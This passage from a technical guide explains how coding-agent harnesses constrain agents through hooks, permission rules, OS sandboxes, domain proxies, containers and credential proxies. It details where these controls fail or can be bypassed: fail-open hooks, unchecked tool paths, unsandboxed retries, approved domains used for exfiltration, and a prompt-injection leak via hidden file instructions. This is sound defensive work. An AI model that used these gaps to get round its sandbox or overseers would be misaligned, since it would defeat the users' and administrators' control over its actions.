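A sensible next step for the agent is to run the failing test, fix the code and commit again without the flag. This time the script exits with code 0, the ordinary permission check follows, and git runs its own hooks. The agent could also report that it can't make the test pass.

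The script blocks harmless commits whose messages mention `--no-verify`. It also misses commits that skip the checks some other way, because it only searches for two strings. A more careful script could parse the command, but a team that needs certainty should repeat the checks on the server.

A deny rule, such as `Bash(git commit *--no-verify*)`, could refuse the same command without a script that might crash, but it wouldn't provide the hook's explanation. Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for a hard refusal.

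### When the hook itself breaks

Unix programs conventionally return exit code 1 when they fail, so a developer may write a hook that returns 1 when it finds a violation. Claude Code will run the call anyway, and the user will see an error notice in the transcript too late to stop it. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a blog post from July 2026, calls this the biggest trap in the system.

Hooks also fail open on other faults by default. Since version 2.1.295, users can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, as in the example above.

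| What happens to a `PreToolUse` script | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| It exits with code 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
| It exits with code 1 and prints no JSON | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| It can't start, for example because of a mistyped path | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| It runs past its time limit | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
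| It prints malformed JSON and exits with code 0 | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| It overlooks an error of its own and exits with code 0 | The call continues | The call continues |

The last row is easy to miss. If `jq` is not installed, a script without `|| exit 2` on its first working line continues with an empty command, finds nothing wrong and exits with 0, so Claude Code gets no sign of the failure. To fail closed, a hook therefore needs both the setting and a script that catches its own errors.

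Failing open is a reasonable default for a hook that formats code or sends notifications, because a typo in its path would otherwise halt all work, but it is the wrong default for a hook that enforces a rule. Claude Code's behaviour also varies with the kind of hook and the platform. An Agent SDK hook that times out blocks the call. On Windows without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, a failing script can block the call even with `onFailure` unset. Anthropic suggests testing the hook by configuring it with the script missing and checking that Claude Code refuses the next command.

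### Calls that a hook doesn't check

A hook runs only when the agent makes a tool call that fits the hook's matcher. If the user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reads doesn't run. A `Read` deny rule covers this case, so Anthropic recommends one for files that must stay out of the model's context.

Matchers can also be too narrow. On Windows, the agent may run commands through a separate PowerShell tool, and a hook that matches only `Bash` won't run for those commands. Anthropic advises matching both. A matcher for an MCP server's tools needs a wildcard after the server's name. Without it, the hook matches nothing and reports no error. New tools can open similar gaps. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands to watch their output, and `Bash` hooks have covered those commands only since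 version 2.1.314.

Hooks from settings files also run for subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task. For the tools that read and write files, Claude Code converts every path to an absolute path before the hook runs, so a script that guards a directory doesn't have to handle relative paths.

A hook for `Edit|Write` doesn't run when a shell command changes a file, and a hook for `Bash`, like a permission rule, has only the command's text to check. Anthropic suggests adding a hook that gets the list of changed files from git after each command or at the end of each turn. This detects a forbidden edit only after it has happened, so the edit can be reviewed or reverted but not prevented.

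### Are hooks deterministic?

Anthropic's guide says hooks give users "deterministic control" because certain actions always happen, regardless of what the model chooses. Sharma and colleagues use the same phrase. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* calls hooks the only layer that "guarantees anything".

Anthropic's reference is more cautious. It describes the `if` condition as "best-effort", recommends the permission system for hard rules, and warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a tool call. Some Claude Code hooks send the tool call to a second model and use that model's verdict instead of fixed logic.

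Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different steps. Claude Code, not the model, controls when a hook starts. It starts an active hook whenever the agent makes a call that the hook's matcher covers. If the hook returns a valid refusal within its time limit, the call doesn't run, whatever the permission mode. This part of the process is "deterministic", with one exception for mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside Claude Code itself. On a machine with no managed settings and no login for a Team or Enterprise plan, a user-installed mod can approve a call that a hook blocked.

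A hook's verdict is only as good as its script, and it may depend on things outside the call. A hook that checks an online registry can accept a file on Monday and refuse the identical file on Tuesday because someone published a new release in between. Refusing one call also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't reach the same result through another call that the hook doesn't recognise. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* is also wrong to single out hooks, because code enforces permission rules as well, and a rule's pattern can't crash or time out.

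The guarantee holds only while the hook is active. A user can disable hooks with the `disableAllHooks` setting or delete a hook's entry from the settings file. Neither affects hooks that an administrator has put in managed settings, and the administrator can also prevent all other hooks from running. A hook that must constrain the developer as well as the model therefore belongs in managed settings.

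### Settings that run programs

A team can commit its hooks to the project's repository so that everyone on the project has the same ones. Each hook is a program that runs with the full permissions of the user's account. Someone who downloads a stranger's repository therefore also downloads programs that the stranger has chosen to run at particular moments.

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder. Anthropic found that Claude Code was loading a project's settings before the user had answered, so the question came too late to protect a user who was about to say no. Claude Code now waits for the answer before loading those settings. In an interactive session, it runs no hooks from any settings file, including the user's own, until the user accepts the folder.

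Automated sessions remain a weak point because nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. When a script starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode, Claude Code treats the folder as trusted and runs the repository's hooks. Anthropic advises users to review an unfamiliar repository's settings first or turn hooks off for that run. Turning them off also disables the user's own protective hooks, but not those in managed settings.

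Codex loads a project's prefix rules only if the user has trusted that project's configuration. Its rules also carry less risk because OpenAI chose Starlark, a language that the rules engine can run without side effects such as touching files. A hostile rule could still allow a dangerous command, but loading it wouldn't run any commands. The most useful hooks consult something beyond the command, which the same restriction prevents prefix rules from doing.

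Read-only files can keep the agent itself from editing the hook settings.

### A hook for software dependencies

Sharma and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured the effect of a hook of this kind. Most software relies on packages that other people maintain, which a project lists in a file called a manifest. Coding agents often fill in version numbers from what they learned in training, so the version may be old and have known security flaws that a later release has fixed. An agent may also list a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker could then register the name and publish malicious code under it.

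YUL is a hook that checks every manifest before the agent's change reaches the disk. It extracts the packages, looks up the latest release of each in the public registry and blocks the change if a package doesn't exist or the manifest excludes its latest release. An exact version must be the newest one, while an open-ended range such as "2.31 or later" passes. The hook also checks commands that install a specific version. When it blocks something, it lists the correct versions so the agent can try again.

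The test consisted of 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning packages. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent didn't use the expected package, and counted how often the agent's own choice was out of date.

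| Package system | Out of date without YUL: Opus | Out of date without YUL: DeepSeek | Corrected with YUL: Opus | Corrected with YUL: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | none needed | none needed |
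| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | none needed | none needed |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

YUL worked by correcting the agents' first attempts. The agents still tried old versions about as often with the hook as without it (in 29% of runs for Opus and 36% for DeepSeek).

GitHub Actions, a service for automating tasks on GitHub, accounts for most of the outdated choices. It has no install command that looks up the newest version, and both agents wrote an old one from memory in every run. Without GitHub Actions, the share of outdated choices falls to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The agents did well with Python and JavaScript because they mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release automatically, which removed most of the need for a hook.

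The five uncorrected runs show three weaknesses. In two Opus runs, the agent declared a package in a part of the manifest that YUL didn't read. The researchers could extend YUL to read that part, but some projects list their packages in ordinary program code, and no checker can handle every way of doing that. In another Opus run, the agent deliberately kept an older version for compatibility.

In the remaining two runs, DeepSeek rejected the hook's message as a suspected prompt injection. It voiced this suspicion in 11 runs in total, usually because YUL recommended a release newer than DeepSeek's training data. In one run, it concluded that an attacker had invented a version that did exist. Opus never voiced such doubts. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat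 hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode passed on the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating who wrote it. A harness can block a call without the model's agreement, but the model has to believe the explanation to make the right correction.

Sharma and colleagues write that YUL guarantees the absence of outdated packages, but their own results contradict this because YUL failed to read some declarations. The experiment also used Claude Code 2.1.287, which predates the `onFailure` setting, so if the hook had crashed, the change would have gone through. Even when a manifest passes, the package installer may pick an older release from a permitted range.

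The policy is open to question. Some agents had good reasons to use an older version, such as a project's need to run on an old edition of Java. Some teams wait several days before adopting any new release in case it is faulty or malicious, and YUL would block the older version they want in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues counted version numbers and did not report whether the finished programs worked.

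A looser rule would avoid some of these conflicts. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier hook, by Bagmar and Saraf, that blocks a Python install command only if the package is misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It accepts old versions without known flaws, and it caught 10 of 11 simulated attacks. But it checks only the install command, so it would miss a version that the agent writes directly into a manifest.

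## Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, whereas permission rules and hooks check the command before it starts. The harness attaches restrictions when it starts the command, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces them.

To open a file or contact a server, a program makes a system call to the kernel, which already refuses requests that the user's account doesn't permit. A sandbox puts stricter limits on one process and every program it starts, and none of them can remove those limits.

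### A build script under two kinds of check

Suppose a user has a rule that allows `npm run *`, and the agent runs `npm run build`. npm runs the project's build script, which starts a compiler. The compiler loads a plugin that saves a file in the user's home directory and starts another program to download a font. The agent may have written that plugin itself a few minutes earlier.

| What happens | Permission rule | Sandbox |
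|---|---|---|
| The agent requests `npm run build` | Approves the text | No check yet |
| The compiler writes to the project's output folder | No check | Allows the write |
| The plugin writes to the home directory | No check | Refuses the write |
| The download program contacts an unapproved host | No check | Refuses the connection or holds it until someone decides |

The permission rule applies only once, to the command's three words. Anthropic says the sandbox's restrictions still apply when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, argues that text rules cannot reproduce a sandbox's restrictions, because a program can perform the same action through endlessly many commands. It still considers text rules a good guideline for a well-behaved agent.

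Text rules can also make distinctions that a sandbox can't. A push to the main branch and a push to a feature branch connect to the same server, so a sandbox that limits network destinations can't block one and allow the other. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project also lets it delete every file in the project. Claude Code therefore still applies deny rules, and ask rules such as `Bash(git push *)`, to sandboxed commands.

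### The parts on macOS and Linux

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor all use Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with the operating system. The harness writes a profile, which is a list of permitted and forbidden operations, and starts the command under it. A much simplified profile for a project in `/Users/ana/shop` could look like this:

```scheme
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
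(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/shop"))
(deny network*)
```

Later lines take precedence over earlier ones. The command can read any file that Ana can, but it can write only inside the project and can't use the network.

Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland and two other Cursor engineers (2026) explain why Cursor uses it anyway. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Google's Chrome browser also still depends on Seatbelt.

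Linux has no single equivalent, so the products combine several tools. Bubblewrap is a small program that runs a command inside namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own version of the file system or the network. This simplified command runs the same build:

```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
      --unshare-net -- npm run build
```

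The sandbox mounts the whole disk read-only, mounts the project folder again as writable, and gives the build a network with no outside connection.

Landlock restricts file access without building a separate file system. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations it needs in each, and the kernel then refuses that process and its children the same operations elsewhere. Seccomp filters system calls by type. Haugland notes that a seccomp filter can't easily read a file's path, so it can ban a whole kind of operation but can't protect one particular file.

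Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp and falls back on Landlock for compatibility, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as the fallback. Cursor also lets users list files that the agent must not read, and Haugland reports that finding and covering those files is the slowest part of starting the Linux sandbox.

Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A command can use these sockets to get around the sandbox, because the program at the other end may be running outside it with much wider access. In Anthropic's example, a command that can control Docker, which runs containers, effectively has access to the whole machine.

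### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox can be missing without the user noticing. Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, block the kind of namespace that bubblewrap needs, and someone has to change the system's security policy to allow it. If the Claude Code sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit at startup instead.

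Codex is stricter in this respect. If Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy on macOS, Codex refuses to run the command. It also rejects policies that the Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support.

Windows support varies by agent. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so users who want one need WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Cursor's engineers also chose WSL2, because most Windows sandboxing features suit browsers better than general developer tools. Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Its stronger version runs commands under separate accounts with few privileges and adds firewall rules.

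The simplest way to test the sandbox is to ask the agent to create a file in the home directory. If the agent succeeds without asking for extra access, and the user hasn't made that directory writable, the sandbox isn't working. Typing the command at Claude Code's shell prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because commands the user types there normally run outside it.

### The domain proxy

Developers want to write network rules with domain names such as `registry.npmjs.org`, but the kernel handles connections by numeric address. Claude Code therefore allows network access only through a proxy that runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command's network namespace has no other connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks other connections by default. The proxy checks each requested hostname against the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.

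Programs must use the proxy to connect at all. Tools such as npm and curl read its address from their settings and work once the user has approved the host. Most database drivers ignore those settings, so the sandbox blocks their connections even to approved hosts. This is inconvenient, but it keeps programs from bypassing the proxy.

In Codex, the proxy is a separate option. The sandbox starts with network access off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that if a user only turns on network access, commands can connect to any address on the internet. The user must also enable the proxy to limit commands to chosen domains.

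By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

The proxy is also newer and less tested than the kernel features around it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code's network sandbox once allowed all outgoing traffic under a setting meant to block it. Anthropic fixed the error in November 2025 and has since written that seccomp and other established tools were dependable across its products, while a custom proxy failed.

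### Defaults in three products

The sandboxes use similar parts but have different defaults. The table gives the settings for ordinary work on a project as of late 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Commands can read | Nearly the whole disk | The whole disk | Nearly the whole disk, except files the user has hidden |
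| Commands can write to | The project, folders the user adds and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Network | No approved domains at first | Off | Nearly 100 built-in domains |
| Tools inside the sandbox | Shell commands | Shell commands and built-in file operations | Shell commands |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. For folders without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode because the user couldn't easily undo its edits. A Claude Code user has to turn the sandbox on by running `/sandbox` or changing a setting. Until they do, only permission rules, prompts and hooks limit the agent's access to the rest of the machine.

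Cursor's use of a sandbox depends on the run mode. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review, which became the default in May 2026 and runs shell commands in the sandbox when they can work there. The sandbox is optional in Allowlist mode and absent from Run Everything mode.

All three sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), Codex can read anywhere by default. Anthropic notes that Claude Code lets commands read credential files by default and has no built-in list of credentials to block. Compilers and package managers need files from all over the disk, so a narrow limit on reading breaks ordinary work unless someone lists the exceptions. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that limits reading to the project but still lets sandboxed commands use system libraries and developer tools. Claude Code and Codex can restrict reading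 in similar ways.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets similar priorities. The company's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory: limits on network destinations, on writes outside the project, and on writes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the project. That makes sense if the network limits work, because a program that reads a password then can't easily send it to a stranger. But the program's output still enters the model's context, and the agent could copy the password into a file that somebody later publishes.

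File and network limits also depend on each other. An agent without network limits could send out any secret it can read, and an agent without file limits could change a program or settings file used by another process that has full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) concludes that a sandbox needs both kinds of limits.

### Tools and files outside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in `Read` tool runs outside the sandbox, so it can still read a path that the user blocks only in the sandbox's settings. A `Read` deny rule blocks the path for both the tool and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's limits. The web tools, hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox or container so that the same boundary applies to everything.

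In Codex, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls. Since version 1.14, Zed has sandboxed its agent's terminal and fetch tools by default, but not its editing tool.

Code the agent writes can also run outside the sandbox, because the user will probably run it later from an ordinary terminal. For this reason, OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and package installation hooks as sensitive. The sandboxes block the agent from changing certain settings files and parts of the `.git` directory. They can't block changes to the source code, since editing it is the agent's job, so someone still has to review those changes before running the code.

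### Fewer interruptions

Companies promote sandboxes partly as a convenience. If the operating system already limits the damage a command can do, the harness can run it without asking the user. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* compares this with the other ways to avoid permission prompts. The sandbox's auto-allow mode relies on the sandbox boundary in place of the user's approval, auto mode relies on a classifier, and a permission-skipping mode runs commands with almost no check.

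Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% internally. Haugland reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms used the sandbox.

These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, while Cursor counted how often agents stopped. Neither company published the number of sessions or the mix of tasks. A comparison between users with and without a sandbox could also reflect differences in their work. A reduction is unsurprising, though, because auto-allow mode removes most prompts by design. Claude Code also has a mode that keeps the usual prompts for sandboxed commands, and users who choose it will probably see little or no reduction.

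Having fewer prompts doesn't show that users read the remaining ones more carefully. These also matter more on average, because many are requests to go beyond the sandbox. In Cursor, the most common reason for such requests is internet access.

### When a command needs more access

Ordinary commands often need access that the sandbox blocks. A package manager may have to contact a new server, or a deployment tool may keep its records in the home directory. The agent then has to work out why the command failed and ask for more access.

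Early versions of Cursor's agent kept retrying blocked commands without changing their permissions. The engineers added a description of the sandbox's limits to the shell tool and included the restriction responsible in each failure message, sometimes with a recommendation to request more access. Haugland reports that agents then recovered from failures much better and scored significantly higher on Cursor's internal tests. Those recommendations also encourage the agent to ask to leave the sandbox, so the quality of the approval matters more.

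Claude Code handles network access and other failures differently. If a command tries to contact a new host, it stays in the sandbox and waits for a decision on that host. For other failures, the agent may ask to run the whole command again outside the sandbox, with all the user's permissions. The permission mode determines who approves the retry:

| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
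|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user |
| Auto | A classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, because Claude Code runs it |

In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code also lets commands contact hosts outside the allowed list unless the user or administrator has locked that list. With the default settings, the agent can leave the sandbox at any time in this mode, even though a developer who turned the sandbox on may expect it to confine the agent.

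Allow rules can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A rule such as `Bash(curl *)` also allows the agent to retry any matching command outside the sandbox, though the user may have written the rule only to avoid repeated prompts about downloads.

According to OpenAI, Codex's standard mode asks for approval before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. A user can turn these requests off and keep the sandbox, which limits the agent to the access it already has. Cursor sends a retry to a classifier. If the classifier blocks it and the agent still assesses the action as reasonable, Cursor asks the user. Codex can also send requests to a second model, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026).

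#### Why approval is the weak point

The kernel applies the same limits to every operation, but people review permission prompts less consistently. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably legitimate. But a user who has approved nearly everything for weeks may not notice an unusual request.

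The user also has little independent information. Zed's prompts list the extra access requested and the reason the agent gives for it. If hostile text has misled the agent, that reason may mislead the user too.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Cursor's sandbox blocked a harmful command, the agent retried it outside the sandbox, and the user only had to press one key. Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1, 2026.

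Approval can also be unreliable because a file path the user approved could point somewhere else by the time the harness uses it. Zed checks for such a change and refuses to run the command if it finds one.

Companies disagree about how long an approval should last. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) lets employees approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers reusing an approval inadequate and wants a new decision each time an action would break the isolation. NVIDIA's rule better protects against an agent that makes a harmless request first and a harmful one later. But it also produces more prompts, and NVIDIA warns that users get into the habit of approving them without reading. A team could avoid much of this trade-off by approving in advance the few hosts it regularly needs and automatically refusing the rest.

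#### Closing the way out

Claude Code can disable retries outside the sandbox. These settings do so and also stop it from starting without a sandbox:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
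    }
  }
}
```

The deny rules block access to two common credential folders. The domain list lets npm download packages without a prompt, but Claude Code still prompts the user about other hosts. Users can turn on `strictAllowlist` to refuse those hosts automatically in every permission mode.

Some tools don't work inside a sandbox. Docker is incompatible with the Claude Code sandbox, and some command-line tools can't verify secure connections inside Seatbelt. Users can exempt such commands, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. If it runs a file from the project, the agent can edit that file first, so the exemption may allow much more than the command's name suggests. When a tool needs only one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends allowing access to it and keeping the tool in the sandbox.

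These settings constrain the model, but the developer can remove them. An administrator can put them in managed settings, but a developer can still exempt particular commands because Claude Code has no way to lock the list of exemptions. OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in either the read-only or the project-writing sandbox, and they can't override this.

A project's files can loosen a sandbox too. Cursor says it combines the allowed domains in a user's settings with those in the project's settings, unless a team administrator has set the list. Developers should therefore read the sandbox settings in an unfamiliar repository before starting an agent there. Until version 2.1.285, a project could re-enable Claude Code's retries outside the sandbox after a user had disabled them in their personal settings. The user's choice now takes precedence. When an administrator disables these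 retries, Claude Code ignores all project settings that would loosen the sandbox.

### Two leaks and what they mean for allowed domains

The default limits may not prevent a leak like the one in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, where Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs at an unwitting employee's request. Under the defaults in Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox would let a command read the credentials file. In manual mode, it would prompt the employee before the command contacted an unfamiliar server, but the employee believed the task was routine and might well have approved the connection. A deny rule for the file or a strict list of domains would take that decision away from the employee.

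The other leak went to a domain that Anthropic had approved. It involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine with its own list of allowed domains. The list included Anthropic's service because Cowork can't function without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files to that service under somebody else's account. The proxy allowed the traffic because its destination was on the list.

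Every component had worked as designed. The designers had treated the list of approved domains as a set of safe destinations, but a domain usually offers many functions, and some accept data from anyone with an account. Anthropic now calls an entry on the list a "capability grant" because it gives the agent every function available at that domain.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests carrying the credentials issued to that session. The check had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a legitimate Cowork request from a request sent by any other customer's program.

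The same reasoning applies to domains that developers routinely approve. A team may allow GitHub so that its agent can download code, but GitHub also accepts uploads. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leak. Cursor's built-in list includes that domain, along with GitLab and Google's APIs. The list lets routine installations run without prompts and blocks an agent from sending data to unlisted servers. It offers much less protection against an attacker with an account on one of the approved services.

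Codex and Claude Code start with no approved domains, but users will probably add many of the same ones, since it's hard to work on a project that can't download its dependencies. A team handling confidential code can approve a package registry but not general hosting services, or set up its own proxy to check what each request does. Such a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and someone has to write and maintain a rule for each service.

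## Containers, virtual machines and credentials kept outside

Running a whole coding agent in a container or virtual machine isolates its file tools, hooks and MCP servers along with its shell commands. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands, and Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for fully unattended work, even when a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

### What separates the agent from the host

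Linux can give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. Docker and similar tools use this feature to create containers. This command, simplified from an example by Anthropic, starts an agent in a container:

```bash
docker run --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --cap-drop ALL --network none \
  -v /home/ana/shop:/workspace \
  -v /var/run/proxy.sock:/var/run/proxy.sock:ro \
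  agent-image
```

The first line makes the container's own files read-only apart from a temporary folder, removes special privileges and disables networking. The next two lines mount Ana's project and a socket that connects to a proxy on the host. Ana's SSH keys and other projects aren't in the container, so commands run there can't read them. The agent can reach the internet only through the proxy, which can filter domains and log requests.

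The container still shares the host's kernel. That kernel handles every system call from the agent's commands, so a flaw in it could let malicious code escape the container.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor provides this hardware and isolates the machine from the host. Malicious code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Anthropic notes that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than the alternatives, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that simulates devices such as disks.

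gVisor is a compromise between the two. It runs between a container and the host's kernel, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the chat service claude.ai, where each container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer.

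### Start-up time, upkeep and visibility

The table compares the three options. The ratings for slowdown and complexity are Anthropic's.

| | Container | Container with gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | gVisor handles most system calls | Its own |
| What an escape would require | A flaw in the host's kernel or a careless setup | A flaw in gVisor first | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |
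| Slowdown | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Complexity | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |

gVisor's cost depends on the work. Pure computation runs at almost full speed, and simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and building software often involve thousands of small files, so developers may well notice the difference.

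Virtual machines vary in overhead too. Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running small virtual machines, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Claude Cowork, by contrast, has to boot a full virtual machine.

Booting is only part of the wait, because a new machine also needs the project's tools and packages. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic runs the user's setup script once and saves the resulting disk for later sessions. The saved copy expires after about a week, and Anthropic doesn't save one if the script takes longer than about five minutes.

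Each team also has to update the container's tools and list of permitted domains, because Anthropic provides its own container as an example, not as a maintained base image. Rebuilding a development container discards the data in its home directory by default, so developers have to sign in to Claude Code again unless they store that data in a separate volume.

Isolation also hides the agent from security software. Many companies install endpoint detection and response tools on their computers to detect attacks as they happen. When such companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why these tools couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the boundary that contains Claude also keeps the tools out, so they can detect only the hypervisor's process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live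 monitoring. A company that must monitor every program on its laptops may therefore prefer a weaker boundary.

### A development container for unattended work

A development container is a container that a project defines in its repository so that every developer works with the same tools. The editor runs as usual and connects to the container, where the terminal and build tools run.

In Anthropic's example, Claude Code runs as a user without administrator rights, and a firewall blocks every destination that isn't on an approved list. The developer can then turn on a mode that skips permission prompts and leave the agent to work. Warski, a software developer, chose a development container so that the agent could write tests and code and then open a pull request unsupervised, without leaking a private SSH key or reading files outside the project.

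The container mounts the project folder as writable, so the agent's edits and deletions there also take effect immediately on the developer's machine.

The container also holds Claude Code's login. Anthropic warns that a malicious project could cause the agent to send out anything it can access there, including this login, and advises using development containers only with trusted repositories. This is a serious restriction, since unfamiliar code is one of the best reasons to isolate an agent. Teams can limit the damage by keeping SSH keys and cloud credentials out of the container and giving the agent tokens that expire quickly or work for only one repository.

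A firewall that runs inside the container needs extra network privileges, which the example grants. A team can avoid granting them by filtering traffic outside the container.

Developers can get around a development container. Anyone who can write to the repository can change the container's definition, and Claude Code can run without a container. Anthropic therefore calls the container a convention and suggests that companies use device management software if developers must not run the agent outside it. The agent can also edit the definition, which is in the project folder, so developers should check it for changes before rebuilding the container.

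Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs the agent in a small virtual machine instead. The machine has its own copy of Docker, so the agent can start containers without controlling the host's Docker. According to Docker, the product launches Claude Code in a permission-skipping mode by default.

### The git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs the agent by default in a virtual machine on Anthropic's infrastructure. Each session starts with a new machine and a fresh copy of the repository. The agent needs access to the developer's GitHub account to publish its work, but Anthropic keeps the account's credentials on its own servers, outside the virtual machine.

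Suppose the agent has fixed the login bug and runs `git push origin fix-login`. The push then goes through these steps:

1. Git sends the push to a proxy, along with a limited credential. This credential is for the proxy and isn't the developer's GitHub token.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the push. It rejects any push that would delete a branch or publish a tag, which is a permanent label for one version of the code.
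3. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.
4. GitHub applies its own rules and, if they allow the push, updates the branch.

The proxy also handles GitHub API requests, such as reading an issue, but accepts them only for repositories the user has attached to the session. If a script in the virtual machine reads the environment variable that usually holds a GitHub token, it gets the placeholder text `proxy-injected`.

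These checks have changed since the service launched in October 2025, when Anthropic said that the proxy also restricted pushes to the branch configured for the session. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described a limit of this kind in July 2026. By November, Anthropic's documentation stated that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and it referred users to GitHub's branch protection. A push to the main branch that the proxy would once have blocked now reaches GitHub with the developer's real token attached. Teams that relied on the old check lost it without changing any settings, which is a good reason to keep important branch rules on the git server.

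The proxy blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, so common commands that depend on it, such as `gh pr` and `gh issue`, don't work in these sessions. The agent has to use its built-in GitHub tools or an older interface instead.

### What credential separation prevents

An agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its environment. In a new virtual machine without cloud credentials, an agent following the hostile prompt from Anthropic's February 2026 exercise would have had no credentials to find.

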